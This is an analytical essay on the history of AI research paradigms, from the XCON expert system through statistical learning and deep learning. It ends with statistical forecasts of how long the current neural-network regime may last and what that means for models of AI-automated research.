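The model for commercial expert systems was XCON, also known as R1, which John McDermott wrote for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers ordered VAX computers in many combinations, and someone had to check that the parts would work together. McDermott explained in *The Formative Years* that a typical system had about 90 components and that DEC had used the program regularly since January 1980. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

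DEC's XCON had about 750 rules when it entered use. In 1987, Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that it had 6,200, that about half of them changed every year, and that changing them was becoming harder. Because DEC kept introducing new products, its engineers had to revise about 3,100 rules a year, roughly four times the number in the original program, largely to keep XCON up to date.

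Upkeep of this kind can limit a system's size even when nothing in principle prevents further growth. Suppose a team can write or rewrite 1,000 rules a year, and half of all rules need rewriting each year. Once the system has 2,000 rules, the team spends all its time rewriting them and the system stops growing. Doubling the team doubles the limit to 4,000 rules, as long as interference between rules does not increase with their number. In practice it did increase, so larger systems took more work per rule.

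### How the expert-systems market collapsed

Experienced researchers expected trouble well in advance. *A History of AI* describes a 1984 conference session called "The Dark Ages of AI", where Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine that all the start-ups would fail within five years. Koch and Peterson cite a medical program that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had written a rule to exclude it. Cheaper personal computers also took business from the specialised machines that ran many expert systems, and the market for those machines collapsed around 1987.

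The boom may have been mostly in attention and investment. An industry analyst recalls in *AI memories* that the business never grew very large. In *Communications of the ACM*, Haigh calls the boom a bubble inflated by government money and says the real AI winter, a two-decade slump, began when it ended. The American government had strong geopolitical reasons to spend. According to Koch and Peterson, DARPA committed $1 billion to a computing initiative after Japan announced a ten-year programme to build computers for AI.

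Funding for expert systems clearly rose and fell, but the record of their performance is fragmentary. XCON's accuracy, savings and rule count are known, but the usual accounts do not relate them to the hours its engineers worked. The fragments suggest high returns at first and rising costs later, but they do not show that falling returns caused the crash. Investors who had expected artificial doctors could have been disappointed even if the technology had kept improving. Senator observes in *Implications for AI Research* that busts following commercial booms also affect research funding, so money can leave a line of research for reasons that have little to do with its productivity.

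### Learning from counts

The next approach developed inside a company while public funding was scarce. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs compared speech recognition to schemes for turning water into gasoline. Koch and Peterson report that his criticism largely ended American funding for computational linguistics until 1986. IBM nevertheless started a speech group in 1972 under Frederick Jelinek, an engineer trained in information theory.

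Jelinek's group treated recognition as a problem of probability. Given a recording A, the program looks for the word sequence W that maximises

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying W would produce those sounds. The second is the probability that anyone would say W, which the group estimated by counting. In the usual version, the probability of each word depends on the two before it, so the program needs only the counts of three-word sequences in a large collection of text.

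Nobody had to write rules of grammar, but the program needed a great deal of text. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 8 trillion three-word sequences, most of which will never appear in any collection. Considering one more preceding word multiplies that number by 20,000. This was the combinatorial explosion again in a different form, and it gave the statistical approach diminishing returns to data from the beginning.

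Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM applied the same reasoning to translation. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), they estimated the probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in English and French. They tested the system on 73 French sentences with a restricted vocabulary. It reproduced the official English translation for 5 percent of them and gave an acceptable one for 48 percent. A reviewer of an earlier version, for a 1988 conference, had objected that "the crude force of computers is not science".

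As with the early transistor, whether the newcomer was inferior depended on the measure. In a 1993 DARPA evaluation, IBM's system scored higher for fluency than Systran, an established system built on hand-written rules (0.58 against 0.54), but lower for how much of the meaning it conveyed (0.67 against 0.74).

Such comparisons had recently become normal. DARPA wanted to see quickly what its funding was achieving, so in 1987 it held a contest in which programs transcribed recordings that their developers had not heard. Koch and Peterson recount that a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon narrowly lost to a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another. The following year, with five more teams competing, the margin was decisive. Shared tests like these, called benchmarks, then spread to other areas. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning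 Benchmarks* traces them to the late 1950s, but they were dormant throughout the 1970s.

Researchers now considered a problem good if it had a public dataset and a score. They no longer had to agree on how intelligence works, and several kinds of statistical learning flourished at the same time. The most fashionable from the mid-1990s was the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. If the boundary is w·x + b = 0, training minimises |w|² while keeping every example on its correct side at a distance of at least 1/|w|. The gap is 2/|w| wide, so the smallest |w| gives the widest gap.

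This calculation always finds the single best boundary, whereas training a neural network could end at a poor solution. The two methods were often about equally accurate. When Yann LeCun and colleagues compared methods for reading handwritten digits in 1998, a support vector machine and a neural network each had an error rate of 0.8 percent after learning from the original digits and artificially shifted or distorted copies.

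### Features that programs learnt for themselves

Both of those methods could work on raw digits, but most statistical systems needed people to design features first. In vision, researchers wrote formulas that summarised each patch of a photograph, for example by the directions of its edges. A program such as a support vector machine then learnt to classify the summaries. Progress came to depend on better formulas, and there are signs that it was slowing by 2010.

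In the ImageNet contest, which asked programs to identify the objects in photographs, the winner's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that learnt its own features from the pixels, had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the best entry with hand-designed features. Ross Girshick and colleagues later described progress on another standard test, which involved locating objects, as slow between 2010 and 2012, with most gains coming from combining existing systems.

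Speech recognition had already shifted to neural networks. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft reported that replacing one statistical component of their recogniser with a deep neural network cut its word error rate on telephone conversations from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. In translation, neural networks overtook statistical methods a few years later, though this depended on how much data a developer had.

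Of the three approaches, statistical learning gives the best evidence for an S-curve, though that evidence is incomplete. The scores are good data, but they come without figures for the number of researchers or the budgets behind them. Organisers also tended to switch to a harder task once scores levelled off, which cut each series short.

Researchers did record one input, the amount of data, and its returns diminished. In Koehn and Knowles's translation experiments, each doubling of the data raised the phrase-based system's score by about 1.25 points between 6 and 24 million words, but by only 0.85 points between 96 and 386 million.

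Statistical learning also declined differently from expert systems. Researchers moved to a method that performed better, without a collapse in funding or a crisis of confidence among its users.

### Counting words in papers

Published papers provide a check on these dates that does not depend on memory. *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, 2008) analysed some 12,500 papers in computational linguistics. It used a program to group words that tend to occur together into topics, then measured each topic's share of each year's text from 1978 to 2006. The share for probabilistic models began to rise in 1988, while the share for work on meaning and understanding declined sharply until 2001.

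The study also suggests that the new methods came from speech research. Of the ten papers from 1988 most typical of the statistical topics, six dealt with speech or had authors who had published on it, including Brown's group at IBM. Speech recognition belonged to electrical engineering, so this evidence fits an origin in another field better than exhaustion of the older methods. However, speech research seems to surge between 1989 and 1994 only because the archive includes a DARPA workshop held in those years.

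Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, counted words in the abstracts of every paper in arXiv's AI section from 1993 to November 2018. Among the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" declined most in use, while "data", "network" and "performance" increased most. Hao dates the move away from knowledge-based systems to the late 1990s and early 2000s, a decade later than the speech contests. The collection starts too late to show how the change began, and Hao cautions that it contains only a fraction of each year's research. A word such as "network" can also refer to several methods.

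Hao assigns one dominant technique to each decade, from neural networks in the 1960s to neural networks again in the 2010s. Because this scheme divides history by decades, each period of dominance necessarily lasts about ten years. Hao also reports a prediction that the 2020s would bring another change, but the leading systems in 2026 were still based on deep neural networks.

### Neural networks alongside the others

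Neural networks fit badly into any sequence of paradigms because researchers worked on them throughout. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple network that learns from examples. It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what such a device cannot do. For example, no perceptron can output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each weight would have to exceed θ so that either input alone produced a 1, and θ could not be negative because two 0s must produce a 0. The sum of the weights would then also exceed θ, so the perceptron would wrongly output 1 when both inputs were 1.

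An extra layer of units removes this limitation. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, disputes the standard story that the proofs nevertheless showed neural networks were a dead end and that the field rightly dropped them. He argues that the evidence allowed more than one reading, and that the "official" interpretation prevailed because symbolic AI was becoming an established discipline with control over resources. People rewrote the history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s, so whether an anomaly looks decisive in retrospect can depend on which side won.

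The revival produced useful systems long before 2012. By the late 1990s banks were using LeCun's networks to read a substantial share of American cheques. In 2018 the French sociologists Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières described the history of AI as a contest between two traditions, one based on programmed rules and the other on learning from examples, with each dominant in turn.

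On their account, expert systems are a phase of symbolic AI. There is a good case for this, since both kinds of program apply explicit rules to symbols, and Feigenbaum had studied under Simon. In Dosi's terms, adding specialist knowledge was progress along a trajectory. On this view, there were two changes of paradigm between 1956 and 2012, or one every 28 years, while Hao's list implies one about every 11 years.

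### The hardware lottery

Neural networks existed long before they became dominant, and the delay may be partly due to hardware. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that an idea can succeed because it suits the available machines and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Researchers had invented the main components of deep learning by 1989, including backpropagation, the method for training networks with several layers. But ordinary processors carry out instructions largely one after another, so they were poorly suited to neural networks, which need vast numbers of simple multiplications that a machine could do at the same time.

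Graphics chips, which engineers had developed for games and films, do this. Hooker notes that a 2012 system used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, while a system a year later did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Programming languages had earlier favoured symbolic AI, because the main ones it used, LISP and Prolog, handled logic well and made neural networks cumbersome to write.

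AlexNet supports much of this argument. Koch and Peterson describe its design as nearly identical to LeCun's 1989 network, but with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. AlexNet also needed ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs, which nobody could have assembled cheaply in 1989, so hardware alone did not cause the delay. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different machines. In the earlier hazard model, this succession looks most like one that depended on an outside tool becoming available, although slower progress with hand-designed features may have made researchers readier to switch.

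### Two Kuhnian histories

Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, applies Kuhn's scheme directly. He divides the history since the late 1960s into four paradigms, each with an exemplar and a difficulty that the next one eased:

| Paradigm | Exemplar | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Hand-written rules | Getting knowledge out of experts |
| Machine learning | Rules or networks learnt from labelled data | Designing features and labels |
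| Deep learning | Neural networks with many layers | Separate training for each task |
| General intelligence | Pre-trained neural networks | Opaque and unreliable answers |

Dhar's division usefully shows how each approach needed less human preparation of the data than the last, but it is less convincing as an application of Kuhn. The difficulty of extracting knowledge mainly added expense, whereas a Kuhnian anomaly is a result that contradicts expectations. Dhar also gives his last two paradigms essentially the same exemplar, so by his own criterion they could be a single paradigm.

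Koch and Peterson think that symbolic AI never had a paradigm. Its leaders disagreed about whether to imitate human thought, formal logic or the brain, and had no accepted way to settle the matter. Benchmarks then gave researchers something like normal science, with small, steady gains in accuracy but still no common theory. Researchers converged on a single method only after 2012. Koch and Peterson examined 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 and found that publication on deep learning took off in 2013 while work on other methods stagnated, so the other methods' share of papers fell. Research attention has continued to narrow since 2017.

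Their account better explains how researchers could choose between approaches. Kuhn thought there was no neutral standard for comparing rival paradigms, but DARPA imposed one in speech recognition. The agency paid for accuracy, so linguists who had dismissed hidden Markov models as "dumb engineering" did not need to change their minds about what counts as an explanation. The change also brought a Kuhn loss. MYCIN could list the rules behind a recommendation, which a neural network cannot do, and research on how programs might understand stories shrank as statistical methods spread.

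However, benchmarks alone cannot explain the convergence, because they had ranked methods for 25 years while support vector machines, probabilistic models and neural networks all remained competitive. That changed in 2012, when neural networks began to improve reliably with more data and computation and the other methods did not keep up. Koch and Peterson accept this, and add that a benchmark then makes the leading method the safest choice for a researcher's career.

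## How long the current AI regime might last

Deep neural networks have dominated AI research since 2012. Any estimate of when this regime will end depends first on how many regimes preceded it, and people count them differently.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists six landmarks in the development of today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chat training in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. Chat training rewards a model for answers that people prefer, which turned programs that continued a text into programs that respond to a request.

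Someone interested only in the deep-learning era would keep the last four and date the first of those from AlexNet in 2012. Over the whole history of the field, one might count just three beginnings: symbolic AI in 1956, statistical learning around 1990 and deep learning in 2012.

If the hazard rate is constant, the mean length of a regime is again the years observed divided by the number of endings. The short list has two endings in the 70 years since 1956, so the mean is 35 years. The recent list has three endings in the 14 years since 2012, so the mean is 4.7 years.

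| Breaks counted | Mean length, years | Chance of a break within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, 1990, 2012 | 35 | 6% |
| Alexander's six, starting in 1958 | 13.6 | 14% |
| 2012, 2017, 2022, 2024 | 4.7 | 35% |

All three rows describe the same history. The small number of endings adds to the uncertainty. The approximate 95 percent interval is 13 to 289 years for the first mean and 2 to 23 years for the last.

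Lists like these also tend to get denser towards the present, because people remember recent changes in more detail. Alexander's list has no entry between 1967 and 2010, although backpropagation came into use in the 1980s. Two of his six entries date from the last four years.

A forecast of progress should count a discovery only if it changed the returns to research. The list of recent discoveries is probably too long by that standard. METR's original study fitted a single doubling time of seven months to the length of tasks AI models could complete from 2019 to early 2025, a period that includes the arrival of chat training. The study included few models from before 2022, so it could have missed a modest change. The evidence that reasoning models sped up the trend is much stronger.

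### Lindy's law

Alexander's own estimates use only the date of the latest break. They rely on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has. In his example, a visitor who reads that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago has little reason to expect an eruption within the hour, but one who reads that it erupted ten minutes ago has good reason to wait for the next one.

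Suppose a trend will last L years in all, and we come upon it at a random moment when it is t years old. The share of its life that has already passed, t/L, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within s more years if L is less than t + s, or in other words if t/L is greater than t/(t + s). Therefore

probability of ending within s years = 1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

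The probability that a trend of age t ends within a further time s is one half when s equals t, and one quarter when s is a third of t. The median remaining duration is therefore equal to the trend's current age. Alexander writes that a trend lasts about this much longer "on average", but the average is infinite because the formula gives so much probability to extremely long trends.

He dates the transformer to nine years ago, so he expects an equally important advance in nine more years, with one chance in four that it comes within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he counts as sixteen years old, the median is sixteen years and the one-in-four point about five. He dates the trend of scaling up AI from 2019, while admitting that this date is somewhat arbitrary, and gets a 22 percent chance that it ends within two years. Later starting dates give much shorter forecasts:

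| Trend dated from | Age, years | One chance in four of ending within | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 11% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 18% |
| Scaling, 2019 | 7 | 2.3 years | 22% |
| Chat training, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 years | 33% |
| Reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 50% |

Under Lindy's law the hazard rate is 1/t, so it falls as a trend ages. The fall reflects our ignorance of the trend's underlying hazard, since a trend that has lasted a long time probably had a low hazard from the start. It doesn't imply that aging makes a trend sturdier. But if exhaustion ends regimes, the hazard should rise with age.

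This makes it a close relative of the constant-hazard estimate. If we treat every order of magnitude for the unknown hazard as equally likely, then after d endings in T years

probability of another within s years = 1 − (T/(T + s))^d

Lindy's law is this formula with one ending and T equal to the trend's age. For the three endings in the 14 years since 2012, the formula gives a 33 percent chance of another within two years, almost the same as before. But it gives the current regime a 7 percent chance of lasting twenty more years, compared with 1.4 percent if we treat the estimated hazard as exact.

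### Whether we are looking at a random moment

The weakest part of Lindy's law is the assumption that we observe a trend at a random point in its life. People seldom ask how long a trend will last until it has become impressive. If nobody asks during the first third of a trend's life, the transformer's median remaining life drops from nine years to four and a half. But a breakthrough also attracts a lot of attention when it is new. If people ask only during the first half of a trend's life, the median rises to 27 years. We have no good way of knowing which assumption is closer to the truth.

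The law also can't be used to tell when a regime is about to end. If the statistical-learning regime ran from 1990 to 2012, someone applying the law in 1995 would have expected it to last five more years, but it lasted another seventeen. In 2011 they would have expected another twenty-one years, but it ended after one.

Alexander treats his estimate of nine years until the next transformer-sized advance as an upper bound. He grants that the easiest discoveries may come first, but fields usually gain researchers as they age, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel, so the time between advances stays about constant. Chip-making fits this argument, since the industry kept doubling density by hiring many more researchers. AI research has grown unusually fast, so he expects its next major advance sooner than the law predicts.

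### A clock that runs on effort

If advances depend on the amount of research done, a forecaster should measure how long a regime will last in research effort instead of years. When effort has long grown at a steady rate g, cumulative effort grows at that rate too, and doubles every ln(2)/g years. A regime that will end when its cumulative effort has doubled therefore has ln(2)/g years left.

This gives very short forecasts because some inputs to AI have grown so quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimated that hardware spending grows 2.5-fold a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. The figure for researchers below is only an assumption, included for comparison.

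| Measure of effort | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers (assumed) | 1.25-fold | 3.1 years |
| Hardware spending | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Effective compute | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

We can also apply Lindy's law to cumulative effort. Over s years, effort grows by a factor of e^(gs), so the chance that the regime ends in that time is

1 − e^(−gs)

This is a constant hazard of g per year. The chance of the regime ending within a year would be 60 percent if g is measured by hardware spending and 90 percent if it is measured by effective compute.

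The record since 2019 is strong evidence against this version of the clock. If hardware spending grew 2.5-fold every year, cumulative spending rose about 600-fold between 2019 and 2026, or more than nine doublings. A forecaster using the clock would have expected the scaling trend to end at the first doubling and given it about a 1 in 600 chance of lasting this long.

Counting doublings of resources works better, since AI capability has tended to rise by a similar amount with each one. If the regime can continue for as many more doublings as it has had since 2019, and spending keeps growing at the same rate, it will last another seven years, which is the same estimate Lindy's law gives for a seven-year-old trend.

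The time needed for a given number of doublings in spending depends on how fast spending grows. If growth slowed to 25 percent a year, the same number of doublings would take almost 29 years. Progress from this source would be about four times slower, but the regime would not have ended, because each doubling would still bring the same returns.

AI can also shorten the current regime by doing some of the research. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports METR's estimate that AI makes research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. At 1.9 times the usual pace, nine years' worth of research takes less than five. The estimate covers only Anthropic, and researchers elsewhere, including those working on alternatives to language models, may gain less.

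### Looking for a bend

Forecasters would not need these clocks if current data already showed a slowdown. The broadest regular measure of AI capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines at least four benchmark scores for each model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) fixed at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

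Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. It found the same change in METR's time horizons, whose growth accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024. A later Epoch AI analysis found that record-setting models with reasoning have gained 14 points a year in a nearly straight line since September 2024, compared with 6 for those without reasoning.

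Nearly three months without a new record in the summer of 2026 turned out to be little evidence that the trend was slowing. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no model beat it through the end of August, by which time the trend line had reached 165. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That was slightly above the 165.3 that Epoch's line, fitted only to earlier models, gave for the beginning of September.

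A real slowdown would take much longer to recognise. Epoch's 90 percent prediction interval for 1 January 2027 runs from 166.2 to 176.4. If progress had fallen back to 6 points a year in early September 2026, the trend line would still be inside that interval on 1 January, at about 167.3. Even if the best score stayed at 166, it would be only just below the interval.

The newest results show no sign that progress is stopping. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now top the index, and Zvi describes them as level in *AI #195*. Hong also gave both models and four others real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Steadily rising benchmark scores therefore don't show how quickly AI is becoming able to do a whole job.

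The acceleration may not extend to every kind of task either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures and found clear acceleration in three: the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks. For these three, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted later results best. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code without any tools, and a single straight line fitted its results best. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

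The measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. The study was also better designed to find acceleration than a slowdown, since six of its eight candidate curves could follow a straight line or speed up but could not level off.

The index can rise in a straight line while each dollar buys less progress than before. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a gain of 14 points a year is 14 points per tenfold increase, and each tenfold increase costs more than the last. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, if hardware spending stopped growing, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and the index would gain only about 9 points a year. Epoch's chart would then show a bend even though the regime had not changed.

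OpenAI has proposed perplexity as another measure. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that the company has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Because it applies to models before reasoning training, it could show base-model progress slowing even while reasoning kept the overall index rising.

### Whether AI needs a new paradigm

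Many people who expect a plateau think that language models cannot lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alexander replies that even if they are right, AGI may still be near. He compares AI methods to a family tree and asks how far back AGI and today's language models would share an ancestor. A replacement for the transformer that still used deep learning would keep most of what researchers have built. He estimates a 25 percent chance that an advance as big as the transformer or deep learning will come within three to five years, about when believers in language models expect AGI.

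He also argues in Astral Codex Ten that a stall would be brief. Laboratories have little reason to risk money on alternatives while making language models larger keeps improving them. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories tried existing proposals, after which progress would resume where it left off, at the same rate. A new method could also reach full scale quickly. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but much of that time went into building computing power that laboratories now have.

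The arrival of reasoning models supports Alexander's argument, since it caused no delay and raised scores at once. But reasoning training was added to language models, and a replacement for them might well start out worse. Only about a third of such newcomers in Sood and Tellis's study overtook the leader. Even for neural networks, suitable hardware took decades to arrive. Another awkward consequence of Alexander's argument is that if laboratories neglect alternatives while scaling works, fewer will be ready when it stops.

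Combining his two uses of Lindy's law shows how much his forecast depends on this quick switch. His median estimates are seven more years for the scaling trend and nine years until the next advance as large as the transformer. If the two were independent, the trend would have about a 54 percent chance of ending first, leaving a gap of unknown length. His forecast of uninterrupted progress therefore requires a stall in the trend to prompt the next advance. This is the exhaustion hypothesis, and the historical evidence for it is mixed.

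Yann LeCun thinks that AGI may come from deep learning, but not from language models. One of his arguments concerns errors that accumulate. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has an independent probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

(1 − e)^n

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 37 percent chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has almost none. LeCun also points out that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models of 2024 were trained on. He wants systems that learn to predict how the world behaves, and left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds them.

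The argument about errors has weakened. Reasoning models can notice a mistake and go back, so errors are not independent and can be recovered from, and METR's time horizons have grown to many hours. The argument about data is harder to dismiss. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, but people still learn many skills from far fewer examples than a language model needs.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else, such as the explicit rules of symbolic AI. In the 1990s he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he tested them on odd numbers, they copied every digit except the last, which they still gave as 0. A person would have seen that the rule was to copy. Marcus believes larger networks have the same weakness, and that adding training data hides it because fewer cases then fall outside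 the data.

Some hybrids of this kind already exist, since language models now write programs and run them to get exact answers. Marcus regards this as support for his view, while many others see it as ordinary progress in language models. People can agree on everything the systems do and still disagree about whether this counts as a new paradigm.

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, divided the recent past differently, into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He said that the field was returning to an "age of research" with much bigger computers. Scaling up training had given companies a low-risk way to spend money, but the supply of text is finite. He also argued that models generalise far worse than people, which would explain why they do so well on tests and still make elementary mistakes in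 practical use. Hong's results fit that description.

Between November 2025 and September 2026, Epoch's index rose at about 16 points a year, slightly faster than its trend. This is evidence against a slowdown, but not against Sutskever's main claim. He did not predict that progress would stop, and the index cannot show whether the gains came from new ideas or from scale.

Many researchers shared these doubts about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a report published in March 2025, and 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 21 points since then. But the AAAI asked whether current approaches would be enough, not how soon they would stop improving. Someone could answer "unlikely" and still agree with Alexander that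 the missing piece will arrive soon. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether reasoning training counted as a current approach.

### What Forethought assumes about returns

The length of the regime matters most to forecasts in which AI takes over AI research. Forethought, a research group, models what would happen if AI systems replaced all the researchers at an AI company while its computing power stayed fixed. Better software would then supply more research labour, which would improve the software further. Software here means every source of AI progress except added computing power, including algorithms, data and training methods.

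The central parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. Each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p measures how much extra researchers working in parallel speed things up. With the median values of 1.2 for r and 0.3 for p, each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.6, each takes 15 percent longer.

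Forethought's model lowers r by the same amount after every doubling, so that it reaches zero at a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the starting point. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. This assumes that returns decline smoothly under one unchanging rule, which makes the whole period a single regime. Forethought acknowledges that returns might instead fall much sooner, or hold up until software is close to the ceiling.

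The starting value of r depends heavily on judgement. Research on image recognition suggested a value of 1.4. Forethought doubled this because better training also makes models more capable, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. It then lowered the estimate to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer grow, to 1.7 because some past discoveries had depended on ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns would worsen before full automation. The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60 percent chance that r is above 1.

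The original estimate also comes from a field that moved from convolutional networks towards transformers, so it includes some of the gains from changing methods. A forecaster who uses it assumes that such changes will continue.

With these values, Forethought finds about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that ten years would. It thinks fitting thirty years into one would require either a "major paradigm shift" that allowed huge gains without much more effective compute, or a ceiling about 30 orders of magnitude away. The simulations leave out both such a shift and the possibility that the current paradigm stops yielding progress soon after full automation, so Forethought says they understate the chance of extreme results in both directions.

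The omission becomes more serious as progress speeds up. If breaks come with research progress instead of calendar time, a year that contains ten years of progress also contains ten years' worth of risk that the regime will end:

| Progress in one year | Chance of a break, mean regime 35 years | Chance of a break, mean regime 4.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 19% |
| 3 years | 8% | 47% |
| 10 years | 25% | 88% |

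If the longer estimate of how long a regime lasts is right, Forethought's smooth decline in returns is a reasonable approximation even for a year of very fast progress. If the shorter estimate is right, a break would probably come before the end of the year in the fastest simulations, and it could speed progress up, as the break in 2024 did.
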